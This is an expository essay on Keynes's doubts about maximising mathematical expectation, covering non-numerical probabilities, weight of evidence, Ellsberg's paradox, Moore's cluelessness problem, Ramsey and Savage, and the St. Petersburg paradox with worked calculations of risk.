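# Keynes's doubts about mathematical expectation and the St. Petersburg paradox

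## What did Keynes object to in the rule of maximising mathematical expectation?

The mathematical expectation of a gamble, now more often called its expected value, is the sum of the possible gains, each multiplied by the probability of winning it. A ticket that pays £100 with probability 1/4 and £20 with probability 3/4 has an expectation of (1/4 × £100) + (3/4 × £20) = £40. The idea comes from the study of games of chance. Moral philosophers and economists later turned it into a rule of conduct, which says that a person should choose whichever available action has the highest expectation of good.

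In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes doubted that this rule was sound. The *Treatise* is a work of logic, and only its twenty-sixth chapter discusses at any length how probability should guide action. That chapter, which is short and in places tentative, raises several objections to using expectation as a guide to choice. It also discusses the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game whose expectation is infinite although no sensible person would pay a fortune to play it.

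Keynes's objections depend on his view that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. If knowledge of the evidence h justifies believing a to degree α, then a has a probability of degree α relative to h, which he wrote a/h = α. Nothing is probable in itself, just as no place is distant in itself. The relation is still objective, because how strongly h supports a does not depend on what anyone thinks. When new evidence is added, a different relation applies, but the old one still holds.

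Some accounts define probability as the ratio of favourable cases to all cases, or as a frequency in a long series, which makes every probability a number by definition. Keynes took probability to be a logical relation, which can be stronger or weaker without being measurable. He thought it could be measured only in a limited class of cases.

### The rule and the doubts

What Keynes called "normal ethical theory" starts from two assumptions: goodness comes in measurable amounts that add up, and degrees of probability are numbers. Given both, one takes each possible consequence of an action, multiplies its goodness A by its probability p, and sums the products:

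E = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + … + pₙAₙ

The action with the greatest E is the one to prefer.

Keynes had some doubt about applying arithmetic to goodness, but accepted it for the sake of argument. He rejected outright the corresponding assumption about probability. Even if both assumptions held, he thought, mathematical expectation would leave out the amount of evidence behind each probability, which he called its weight. It would also leave out risk, so that an even chance of heaven or hell would be worth exactly as much as a sure state of mediocrity. The eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert had raised the objection about risk before him. The objection to treating probabilities as numbers is the one most closely tied to Keynes's own theory of probability, and he had laid the groundwork for it more than two hundred pages earlier.

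### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes did not accept that insurers' willingness to price risks showed that every probability could be measured numerically. Lloyd's of London would insure practically any risk, but he answered that an underwriter only needs a premium higher than the probability, and sometimes needs no opinion about the probability at all. In August 1912 the rates at Lloyd's for insurance against the election of Wilson, Taft and Roosevelt were 60, 30 and 20 per cent. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal cover against all three would make ten per cent whichever of them won.

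Judges had met the same problem in Chaplin v. Hicks (1911), which Keynes discusses at length. A finalist in a newspaper beauty contest had lost her chance of a prize through the organiser's fault. Fifty finalists were competing for twelve prizes, so one appeal judge put the average chance at about one in four. But the plaintiff had come first in her district, which improved her chance by an amount nobody could state, and the final choice depended on one man's taste. The judge could reach one in four only by setting this evidence aside. On the logical view, the figure is therefore the probability of winning relative to less evidence than the court had.

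Keynes went further and held that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked, even as equal. He was prepared to argue that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. It is then rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella and "waste no time on the debate". He thought the same of scientific generalisations when one rests on more experiments, another on more varied experiments, and a third is wider in scope.

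These cases rest on Keynes's account of what "more probable" means. On this account, one probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty on a path that runs from impossibility to certainty. There are many such paths, and although they can cross, two probabilities on different paths may have no order. Keynes compares this to the likeness between books. A book bound in red morocco is more like one in blue morocco or one in red calf than like one in blue calf, but there may be no answer to whether it is more like the blue morocco or the red calf. Numerical probabilities, such as those of a fair lottery, form one of the paths. A probability that lies off this path can still be greater or less than some numerical probabilities.

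In Keynes's view, saying that a numerical probability always exists, even when we don't know it, confuses a lack of reasoning ability with a lack of evidence. A person who can't reason well enough to see how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion doesn't know its probability. But if the person lacks evidence, more of it would yield a different probability, not a better view of the old one. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out a method for getting a number from the evidence one already has. Keynes relied here on the fact that nobody had suggested one.

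### What this does to choice

If the probabilities have no numerical values, neither do the products of goods and probabilities. Keynes added that knowing the order of the goods and the order of the probabilities does not give the order of the products. In an example that is not Keynes's, one action aims at a good of 3 with probability 0.5, and another aims at a good of 2 with probability 0.8. The second action has the higher product, 1.6 against 1.5. If the first good is worth 4 instead of 3, both rankings stay the same, but the first action now has the higher product, 2.0 against 1.6. Someone who knows only the rankings cannot tell these two cases apart. Rankings are enough, without any multiplication, when the same action has both the greater good and the higher probability.

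It follows, Keynes wrote, that which of two goods we have a duty to pursue "may be indeterminate". If there is always a right answer, we must reach it by a direct judgment of the situation as a whole. This is an uncomfortable conclusion, because he offers no method for making this judgment and no way to settle disagreements about it. But rejecting his theory of probability does not remove the difficulty, because, as he pointed out, someone who believes that a numerical probability exists but is unknown is no better able to decide how to act.

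### Condorcet and the long run

The usual defence of the rule relied on repetition. In a paper of 1781, Condorcet argued from Bernoulli's theorem, an early form of the law of large numbers. Under this theorem, if every trial has the same probability p of success, the proportion of successes in a long enough series is very likely to be close to p. So a person who follows expectation every time should do well over many choices.

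Keynes replied that the theorem holds only if learning the results of some trials would not change the probabilities of the others, and that this is rarely the case. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, and we have no idea which, the probability of heads at each toss is 1/2. But equal numbers of heads and tails are impossible, because every toss must give the same result.

Suppose we add stakes to Keynes's example, so that each toss costs £1 and pays £3 for heads. The expected gain is 50p per toss, and the player must commit to 1,000 tosses before seeing any of them. With an ordinary fair coin, the player will finish roughly £500 ahead and is almost certain not to lose. With Keynes's coin, the expected gain is still £500, but repetition does not even out the results, and the player has an even chance of gaining £2,000 or losing £1,000.

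The statistician Christian Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, complains that Keynes confuses the true probability in a model with somebody's estimate of it. Tosses of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias are independent given the bias, and become dependent only when one averages over what the bias might be. This is a fair statistical criticism, but the person deciding whether to play does not know the bias and has to average, so Keynes's point against Condorcet still holds. Robert also calls Part IV, which includes the chapter on conduct, a "short metaphysical digression" with no bearing on statistical inference. He is right that it has no bearing on inference, but the chapter is about choice.

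Keynes had removed only the long-run argument for the rule. He had not shown that the rule is wrong, and its later defenders did not need that argument.

### Moore and the far future

Despite these objections, Keynes was not a sceptic about judging actions by their consequences. In the same chapter he replies to G. E. Moore, who came much closer to such scepticism. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore observed that an action's effects continue through an infinite future, while we can foresee a few centuries at most. He argued that we cannot say any action is even probably right unless we have reason to believe that its later effects will not generally reverse the balance of its earlier ones. He suggested that such a reason might lie in the way an act's effects seem to diminish with time, until after a hundred years it makes no difference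 what was done. He offered this only as something that might be proved, and Keynes does not mention it.

Keynes objected that Moore had shown a lack of certainty and mistaken it for a lack of probability. Suppose that goods add up, that one of two actions looks better in the near future, and that we cannot tell their distant effects apart. Then we may apply the Principle of Indifference, which treats alternatives as equally probable if we have no more reason to expect one than another. Any remote benefit is as likely to follow one action as the other, so we can leave the distant future out of the comparison and choose the action that looks better in the near future. Keynes worried more about whether a greater good in one part makes a greater good in the whole more probable. This is hard to justify if the value of a whole is always "organic", that is, not a sum of the values of its parts.

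Philosophers now discuss Moore's problem as "cluelessness". Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects the idea that effects fade. Helping someone across a road shifts many strangers' days by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children go on to do. Nor should we expect the remote effects to cancel in fact. If n independent effects each add or subtract the same amount with equal chance, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of n. But the effects can cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. This is essentially Keynes's answer. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that we should decide on the visible considerations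 because the invisible ones give no guidance.

The answer depends on the Principle of Indifference, which James Lenman, whose 2000 paper set off much of the modern debate, holds to be false. The unrestricted principle certainly leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of 1/2 by treating red and not-red alike, or 1/n by treating each of n colours alike. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, even if nobody can yet state it, and that it clearly applies to pairs of exactly matching stories. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, holds that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in any kind of practical reasoning.

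A worse difficulty arises when the evidence about the distant future is conflicting rather than absent. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of later populations. There are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Keynes had assumed that we have no means of discriminating between the remote results, but here we have several, which point in opposite directions. The case resembles his example of the high barometer and the black clouds, and by his own account such a case may have no answer. So his reply to Moore seems to work where we have no evidence about the far future, but his doctrine of unrankable probabilities weakens it where the evidence conflicts. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, denies that Greaves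 can separate the simple cases from the complex ones. If that is right, Keynes's reply is in doubt even in the cases where it seemed to work.

### Ramsey's bets and Savage's axiom

Keynes had relied on there being no method for measuring ordinary probabilities. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a young mathematician and philosopher at Cambridge, supplied one. According to Carlo Zappia's *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 years* (2021), Ramsey did not accept that rational people perceive the same logical relations between evidence and conclusion, and he measured belief by betting instead. In its simplest form, the method is to ask what someone would pay for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. If they would buy or sell at 60p, their degree of belief in rain is 0.6. If they would also pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry, they would spend £1.20 on a pair of tickets that pays exactly £1. To avoid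 such sure losses, their prices have to obey the laws of probability.

Many have thought this settled the matter. Patrick Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, found it hard to think of another much-discussed book on probability "as badly thought out as Keynes'".

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), turned the approach into a general theory of choice. One of his axioms, completeness, requires that a rational chooser either prefer one of any two actions or be indifferent between them. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms has a definite numerical probability for every event and acts as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. In a passage that Zappia quotes, Savage admits some temptation to let certain pairs of actions be incomparable, but conjectures that this "would prove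 a blind alley", with much loss of power and little gain in realism. He also named Keynes as someone who would object to another of the axioms.

This does not refute Keynes, because the betting method yields a single number only if the person has a single price at which they would take either side of the bet. Keynes's underwriters had a price for selling insurance and no reason to buy it at the same rate. Imagine someone who will buy the rain ticket at 30p or less and sell it at 60p or more, and who will buy the dry ticket at 40p or less and sell it at 70p or more. No set of trades at these prices guarantees this person a loss, because the two tickets together cost them at most 70p to buy and bring in at least £1.30 when they sell. Avoiding a sure loss rules out some prices, but it does not require the buying and selling prices to be equal. That requires completeness, which Keynes would have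 refused to grant. Savage insisted on completeness because he thought a theory without it would be less useful. He may have been right about that, but it does not prove that Keynes's probabilities do not exist.

B. O. Koopman was among the first to pursue this approach, in *The Axioms and Algebra of Intuitive Probability* (1940). Zappia, following the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, traces a line from Keynes through Koopman and the statistician I. J. Good to theories in which a probability can be an interval and some probabilities cannot be ranked against each other. In these theories, the belief in rain just described would have a probability ranging from 0.3 to 0.6.

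A person whose probability is an interval still needs a rule for choosing what to do. Greaves represents such a state of belief by a set of probability functions and compares three rules. Suppose someone offers the rain ticket at 45p. The expected profit from buying it ranges from a loss of 15p to a gain of 15p, and the profit from declining is zero. A liberal rule forbids an action only if some alternative does better on every function in the set, so the person may buy or decline. A restrictive rule forbids an action if some alternative does better on at least one function, so it forbids both, although the person has to do one or the other. The third rule allows that it can be indeterminate whether an action is permissible, which is what Keynes had concluded about the choice between a greater good and a likelier one.

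## Should the amount of evidence behind a probability affect a choice?

Even when a probability has a definite number, the number does not show its weight, the amount of evidence behind it. In the sixth chapter of the *Treatise*, Keynes wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but "it will always increase its 'weight'". He described weight metaphorically as measuring the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as measuring the difference between them.

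Keynes's clearest illustration uses two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The other holds them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but this probability has more weight in the first, because we know the proportion of black to white balls.

Keynes denied that the weightier of two probabilities is more likely to be the correct one, because on his theory each probability correctly states a relation to its own evidence. Greater weight also doesn't always reduce the margin of error. He imagined a quantity that could be any whole number from 5 to 9, with the lower values more likely. Further evidence might show that it must be 5, 8 or 9, which would add weight but widen the margin of error. Weights are also often impossible to compare. If one argument for a conclusion uses all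 the evidence of another and more, it has the greater weight, but where the evidence does not overlap, there may be no way to say which argument has more.

### Keynes's question

In chapter XXVI Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing" but leaned towards yes. He saw "a good deal to be said" for preferring, other things being equal, the action that carries the least risk and whose results we know most about. Earlier, in chapter VI, he had been unsure whether the weight of evidence had much practical significance, and had found it hard to think of a clear example.

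Keynes thought that two older maxims left the question unsettled. Bernoulli held that we must take into account all the information we have, and Locke that we must get all the information we can. But if little can be known about one of the options, a person may follow both maxims and still have to choose between a probability based on much evidence and one based on little. Locke's maxim also needs a limit, because at some point further inquiry is not worth the trouble, and Keynes saw no evident principle for finding that point.

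### What free evidence is worth

Ramsey answered part of this in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages on "Weight or the Value of Knowledge". According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the note sketches a version of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The theorem is that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change which action is best.

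We can use Keynes's second urn as an example by adding some details of our own. Suppose the urn holds 100 balls, every number of white balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a player wins £100 by correctly naming the colour of the next ball. With no evidence, the expectation is £50 for either colour. Now suppose the player first sees one ball drawn and put back. If it is white, the probability that the next ball is white rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and if it is black, the probability of black rises by the same amount. Either way, naming the colour just seen gives an expectation of about £67, so seeing the ball is worth about £17. Seeing a ball drawn from the first urn is worth nothing, because the player already knows the proportions.

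Good's proof generalises this. For each action j and each possible result k of an observation, let g(j, k) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result, while someone who does not look must choose a single action for all of them. The theorem compares the two:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

The left side, which represents the person who looks, can't be smaller, because that person could always ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that looking does not affect the outcome. Lighting a match to make sure that it is dry violates this assumption. The proof also assumes that the chooser expects to draw the right conclusion from the evidence and act on it.

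Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem from C. D. Broad, who discussed it before Keynes, to A. J. Ayer in 1957. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should rely on everything they know about the race rather than just the fact that the champion jockey is riding. On the logical view, each body of evidence yields a correct probability, so it is unclear why one should be the better guide. In 1931 Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who had spent a year in Cambridge, published an argument close to Good's. Good answered Ayer that the evidence we already have is a kind of record, and that consulting it is one more free observation. If so, Good's theorem supports Bernoulli's maxim as well as Locke's.

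It also suggests stopping when the next piece of evidence would cost more than the expected gain from it. The player in the example should pay up to about £17 for a look. But this calculation requires a numerical probability for every result the inquiry might have, and Keynes thought that we often have no such numbers. *On Keynes's conception of the weight of evidence* argues that in practice people often decide when to stop by estimating how much they do not know, but concedes that this is not a rational principle for stopping. New evidence may also increase this estimate instead of reducing it. For example, a geologist's report of an unmapped fault under a mine adds to the evidence but also shows that more is missing than anyone had supposed.

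Torsell treats Keynes's question as an early form of Ayer's, but Ayer compared two probabilities of the same event, one based on more of the available evidence. Keynes also asked about separate options, where the evidence about one of them is bound to remain limited. Suppose the player may draw once from either urn, wins £100 for a white ball, and cannot look first. The player cannot gather more evidence, so the theorem does not help. The expectation is £50 from either urn, so anyone who maximises expected utility will be indifferent between them, but Keynes doubted whether they should be.

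### Weight as resistance to new evidence

Bayesians, who represent a person's beliefs by a single set of numerical probabilities and revise it as evidence comes in, can reply that such a set already reflects the difference between the urns. After one white ball is drawn, the probability of white stays at 0.5 for the first urn and rises to 0.67 for the second. Keynes remarked that the more we know about something, the less each new item of experience is likely to change our opinion. Perhaps weight is just this resistance to change, in which case the theory of choice has not left out a separate quantity.

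However, a probability can gain weight and become less firm. Suppose we take a coin to be ordinary, and then learn that it came from a box holding equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. The probability of heads is still 1/2, and because we have more evidence than before, its weight has increased by Keynes's definition. But it has lost almost all its firmness, because a single toss will now move it to 0 or 1, whereas before a toss would hardly have changed it.

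The reply also gives Bayesians no reason to prefer one urn to the other, though they can describe how the urns differ. If a probability is likely to change soon, that is a good reason to wait or to prefer a reversible action. But in a single draw the player learns nothing more before the game ends, so the firmness of the probability makes no difference to the expectation.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people do let the amount of evidence behind a probability affect their choices. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that reasonable people make and do not wish to give up, even though they conflict with Savage's axioms. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

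| Bet | Red (30) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common choices are A over B and D over C. Let r, b and y be the person's probabilities for the three colours. Since every bet pays either $100 or nothing, the best bet is the one most likely to win. Choosing A over B therefore requires r > b. Choosing D over C requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, whatever the utility of $100. The choices also break what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same as each other if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D, so the yellow outcome should not affect either choice.

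Keynes's concept of weight can explain these choices. If black and yellow are equally likely, A and B each have a 1/3 probability of winning, and C and D each have a 2/3 probability. But only the probabilities for A and D rest on a known number of balls, so someone who breaks ties in favour of the weightier probability will choose A and D.

Ellsberg proposed a rule that gives the same result. It averages a bet's expected utility under the person's best estimate of the probabilities with its lowest expected utility under any probabilities they consider reasonable. The more confident they are in the estimate, the more weight it gets. If the two get equal weight and we treat dollars as utilities, A is worth 33.3 and B only 16.7, since there may be no black balls. D is worth 66.7 and C 50. The rule cannot explain why some people prefer B and C, and Ellsberg thought these people no less reasonable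 than the majority.

Ellsberg found the connection with Keynes only after he had devised his paradox. Zappia recounts that the 1961 article took its distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, and that Ellsberg turned to the *Treatise* in his doctoral thesis of 1962. The *Treatise* gave him a way to explain the paradox, and in the thesis he praised Keynes and his successors for an approach that "admits vagueness as an explicit factor without apology".

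### Are these choices irrational?

Ellsberg anticipated the objection that people might choose A and D by mistake and correct themselves once someone explained the axioms. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015) explains that he was interested in "deliberate decisions", made after plenty of time to reflect on Savage's axioms, and that he tried his examples on colleagues at several universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A number of them kept to their choices after reflection, and Ellsberg reported that Savage was one of them. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought the violations merely showed that people needed to learn the theory.

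Raiffa also offered an argument, in which a fair coin decides which bet a person gets. Under the first plan they get A on heads and D on tails, and under the second they get B on heads and C on tails. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C would seem bound to prefer the first plan. But the two plans are equally good, because each gives an even chance of $100 whatever colour comes up. If the ball is red, for instance, the first plan wins on heads and the second on tails.

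Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had changed the problem. This seems right, because the coin replaces an unknown chance with a known one, and a person can consistently be indifferent before the toss and have a preference after it. But such a person can lose money. Suppose they would pay $5 to exchange B for A, or C for D. They hold the first plan and are offered the second plus $1, which they accept because the plans are equally good. Once the coin has landed, they pay $5 to exchange their bet for the one the first plan would have given them. They are certain to end up $4 worse off than if they had kept the first plan. They can avoid this loss by foreseeing it and refusing the first exchange, but then they are turning down an offer that, taken by itself, is $1 better.

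This person loses money only because they will pay for weight. Someone who uses weight only to break ties would not pay even a cent to exchange B for A, so they cannot lose money this way. Keynes asked about equal probabilities, and his tentative yes is fairly safe in that case, although it still conflicts with Savage's axiom. Giving up some expected value for the sake of better evidence is harder to defend.

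### Weight in Keynes's economics

Keynes's later economics deals with people who take that larger step. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he argued that investment depends on both what people forecast and how confident they are in their forecasts. He warned that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to his old chapter on weight. An investor may think a railway as likely to pay as a familiar business, and still hold back because there is so little evidence about the railway. In a 1937 article, which Zappia quotes, Keynes wrote that we usually have "only the vaguest idea of any but the most direct consequences" of what we do.

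Keynes made the connection explicit in 1938, in letters to Hugh Townshend, who had written to him about the book. They discussed the liquidity premium, the return people will forgo to hold money or something they can quickly turn into money. Zappia reports that Keynes was inclined to associate the risk premium with probability, and the liquidity premium with what the *Treatise* had called weight. Keynes wrote that holding money gives "an increased sense of comfort and confidence".

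On this view, people give up interest to hold cash because they would rather not rely on forecasts backed by little evidence. This describes how they behave but does not settle whether they are right to do so. Ramsey and Good's theorem would justify giving up part of that interest, because a person who holds cash can wait for more evidence before committing it. Holding cash also offers the comfort of not having to rely on a poorly evidenced forecast, but the theorem gives no reason to give up interest for that comfort.

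The letters also bear on whether Ramsey had changed Keynes's mind about probability. Keynes told Townshend that on his theory probabilities were not numerical, "quite apart from their weight or value", which suggests that he had not given way on this point. *Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges on subjective probability* goes further, arguing that he accepted Ramsey's betting method only in the special case where weight equals 1, its maximum. That reading treats weight as a quantity on a scale. Keynes does so in one illustrative formula in the *Treatise*, but in its chapter on weight he says that we usually cannot even tell which of two arguments has more weight.

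## What did Keynes conclude from the St. Petersburg paradox?

Keynes thought that mathematical expectation left out risk as well as weight, and the St. Petersburg game was his main example. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one shilling if this happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and 2^(r−1) shillings on toss r. How much should Paul pay Peter beforehand to make the game fair?

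Heads first appears at toss r with probability (1/2)^r, so every possible prize adds the same amount to Paul's expectation:

(1/2)^r × 2^(r−1) = 1/2

If the players agree to stop after n tosses, and Paul gets nothing when all of them are tails, his expectation is n/2 shillings. If there is no limit on the number of tosses, his expectation is infinite. Paul should then pay any sum Peter asks, according to the rule of expectation, even though half the time he will get back only one shilling.

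Nicholas Bernoulli posed an early version of the problem, using a die, to the mathematician Montmort in 1713. According to *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010), Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728 and remarked that no sensible person would pay 20 ducats to play. The paradox is named after the St. Petersburg Academy, which published a solution by Nicholas's cousin Daniel in 1738.

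### The earlier solutions

Poisson and Condorcet held that the game contradicts itself, because Peter promises more than he can pay. Keynes wrote that if heads first came at the hundredth toss, Peter would owe a mass of silver "greater in bulk than the sun". (By our calculation, this is too high. The volume of 2^99 shillings would be about 300 times the Earth's, while the sun's volume is more than a million times the Earth's.) If Peter had 2^20 shillings, about a million, and paid what he could, the game would be worth only 11 shillings. But Keynes replied that one can imagine a Peter able to pay, and that the stakes could be grains of sand or molecules of hydrogen.

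D'Alembert suggested that very long runs of tails never happen. Nicholas Bernoulli had made the milder proposal of counting sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He ignored every prize after the fifth toss, which makes the game worth 2½ ducats. Neugebauer asked people what they would pay for versions with different limits on the number of tosses, and found that they offered no more when the limit was above six. So people may well ignore the rarer prizes, but this doesn't show that they should.

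Buffon set 1/10,000 as the limit below which a chance can be disregarded, because a man of fifty-six disregards a 1/10,000 chance of dying within the day. Keynes answered that this was the chance for a man of fifty-six taken at random, and that the man who disregards it knows he is in good health. He also quoted Gibbon, who asked whether we should feel perfectly easy if a lottery with ten thousand tickets were choosing someone to die at once and one ticket bore our name.

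In a passage of 1768 that Keynes quotes, d'Alembert also raised a more general doubt. He agreed that an expectation increases with the prize and the probability, but he did not see why it should be proportional to the probability rather than to some power or other function of it, or why one should simply add up the expectations when there are several possible prizes. Keynes noted that d'Alembert "only brought himself into disrepute" by saying this, but thought it hard to deny that the objection had some force in extreme cases.

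Daniel Bernoulli's solution was that money matters less to people the more they have. He assumed that the importance of a small gain dx is inversely proportional to the fortune x to which it is added:

dy = k dx/x, and so y = k log(x/a)

where y is what Keynes called the "moral" fortune and a and k are constants. On this formula a man with £1,000 may reasonably pay about £6 to play for £1 units. Cramer had offered two other solutions. If all sums above 2^24 are equally desirable, the fair stake is £13, and if pleasure grows with the square root of the money, it is about £2.9. (Keynes gives this as £2 9s., apparently misreading the decimal, since £2.9 is £2 18s.) Nicholas complained to his cousin that this did not solve the problem, which was what one player fairly owes the other, and not how much use a player has for the money.

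Keynes dismissed these as "arbitrary hypotheses". He conceded that they could make the stake finite, but claimed that the stake would still be "paradoxically large" under any reasonable law of diminishing value. This is odd, because he had just quoted stakes of a few pounds. By our calculation, even a man with £1 billion would pay only about £16 under Bernoulli's formula.

Karl Menger raised a much stronger objection in 1934 by making the prizes grow faster. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before. Their logarithms to base 10 are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is again infinite. The same method works against any utility function with no upper limit.

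Peters (2011) argues in *Menger 1934 revisited* that Menger's proof fails because it leaves out the price of the ticket. On a logarithmic scale, losing one's whole fortune is an infinite loss, so Bernoulli's criterion never recommends paying one's whole fortune for a ticket. The smallest prize in Menger's own game is also more than six times the player's fortune, so the game is worth a high price. Both points are correct, but a small change to the game avoids them. Suppose it pays nothing unless the first ten tosses are all tails, and pays Menger's prizes after that. The expected utility is still infinite, so Bernoulli's criterion tells someone with £1,000 to pay £999 for a game that pays nothing 1,023 times out of 1,024. Peters defends the logarithm differently, as the growth rate of a fortune over endlessly repeated bets, but admits that this does not help with a game offered once in a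 lifetime.

Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Such a limit is fairly plausible for what money can buy, but less so for goodness in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone with all the wealth they could use might still want their friends, and then strangers, to be as fortunate.

### Keynes's measure of risk

Keynes thought that each of the earlier solutions explained part of our reluctance to take Paul's place in the game. We doubt that Peter would pay, we would not know what to do with so much money or sand, and we don't believe that we would ever win it. Keynes added that we do not think it rational to risk an infinite sum, or even a very large finite one, for an infinitely larger sum that we are infinitely unlikely to get. The right assumptions about the game can remove the first three doubts, but not this one. "It is primarily the great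 risk of the wager which deters us," he wrote, and he expected a development of the theory of risk to remove what was left of the paradox.

He had already defined risk for a single good A with probability p of success and q of failure. If E = pA is the expectation, the risk is

R = p(A − E) = pqA = qE

By the ordinary theory, E is the sacrifice worth making for the chance of A, and q is the probability that the sacrifice will be in vain. A 1/2 chance of £50 and a 1/4 chance of £100 both have an expectation of £25, but the risk, R, is £12.50 for the first and £18.75 for the second. Relative risk, R/E, equals q, so it is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

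The St. Petersburg game has many prizes, and Keynes did not say how to calculate R for them. We extend his formula in a natural way by multiplying each prize's excess over E by its probability, for every prize larger than E, and adding the results. With only one prize, this gives his formula. If the game stops after 100 tosses, E is 50 shillings, and the smallest prize above E is the 64 shillings for heads at the seventh toss. The 94 prizes above E together contribute 47 shillings to the expectation. The probability of winning any of them is 1/64, so we subtract E times this probability, or about 0.8 shillings, which leaves a risk of about 46.2 shillings.

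| Most tosses allowed | Expectation E (shillings) | Risk R (shillings) | Relative risk R/E | E − R (shillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 46.2 | 0.92 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 494.5 | 0.99 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 499,989.5 | 0.99998 | 10.5 |

If Paul paid the full 50 shillings for a game capped at 100 tosses, he would lose money 63 times out of 64. This supports Keynes's remark that the relative risk of a capped game can be "almost unity".

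Keynes did not say how much to deduct for risk, only that we may have to take a relative risk close to 1 into account. Deducting all of the risk R from the expectation E gives sensible prices for the capped games, but the price rises by about half a shilling whenever the cap doubles, without limit. In the uncapped game, E and R are both infinite, so their difference is undefined. A high relative risk also isn't enough to justify refusing a bet. A one-in-twenty chance of £1,000 has a relative risk of 0.95 but is well worth £1.

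### The conventional coefficient

Keynes also gave a formula that combines probability, risk and weight in a single number, by which one could multiply a good:

c = 2pw / ((1 + q)(1 + w))

Here w is the weight of the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The coefficient c is 1 when success is certain and the evidence complete, and 0 when either p or w is 0. For an even chance of £100, c is 1/3 when w is 1, so the chance is worth £33. If w is 1/2, it is worth £22.

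The economist Michael Emmett Brady treats this as a serious theory of choice. In *Why is Clive Bell, an Artist with no Training in Logic, Mathematics*, Brady (2024) calls it a "nonlinear, non-additive decision weights approach" and complains that Ramsey never understood it. His description of the formula is accurate, since c is not proportional to p and the coefficients of a set of alternatives need not add up to 1.

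But Keynes introduced c with the words "We could, if we liked, define a conventional coefficient". On the next page he wrote that the solution was unlikely to be a more complicated function of probability, of the kind d'Alembert had suggested and he had just "exemplified". He suggested that we might instead need to judge directly, as with probabilities that have no numbers. Zappia, who is sympathetic to a formal reading of the *Treatise*, accepts that Keynes did not think the solution lay in such a function, and treats c as an example of how probability and weight might be combined.

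Keynes was right not to rely on the coefficient c. If we apply it with full weight to each prize in the St. Petersburg game, each prize adds at least a quarter of a shilling instead of half a shilling. A game of up to 100 tosses is then worth about 25 shillings, but the uncapped game is still worth an infinite amount. Ordinary bets raise a worse problem. Each side of a fair coin has a coefficient of 1/3, so a bet that pays £101 on heads and £102 on tails would be worth about £68, less than a sure £100, even though it always pays more than £100. Keynes defined c only for a single good, so he did not make this mistake, but a general rule of choice would have to avoid it.

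### Does diminishing utility already allow for risk?

Economists usually reply that their utility functions already allow for risk, so subtracting R as well would count it twice. If each extra pound adds less utility than the last, a sure sum is better than a gamble with the same expectation. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) describes such utility functions as embodying risk aversion, and as "the central pillar of modern economic theory". With a square-root utility function, for example, a 1/4 chance of £100 is worth only £6.25.

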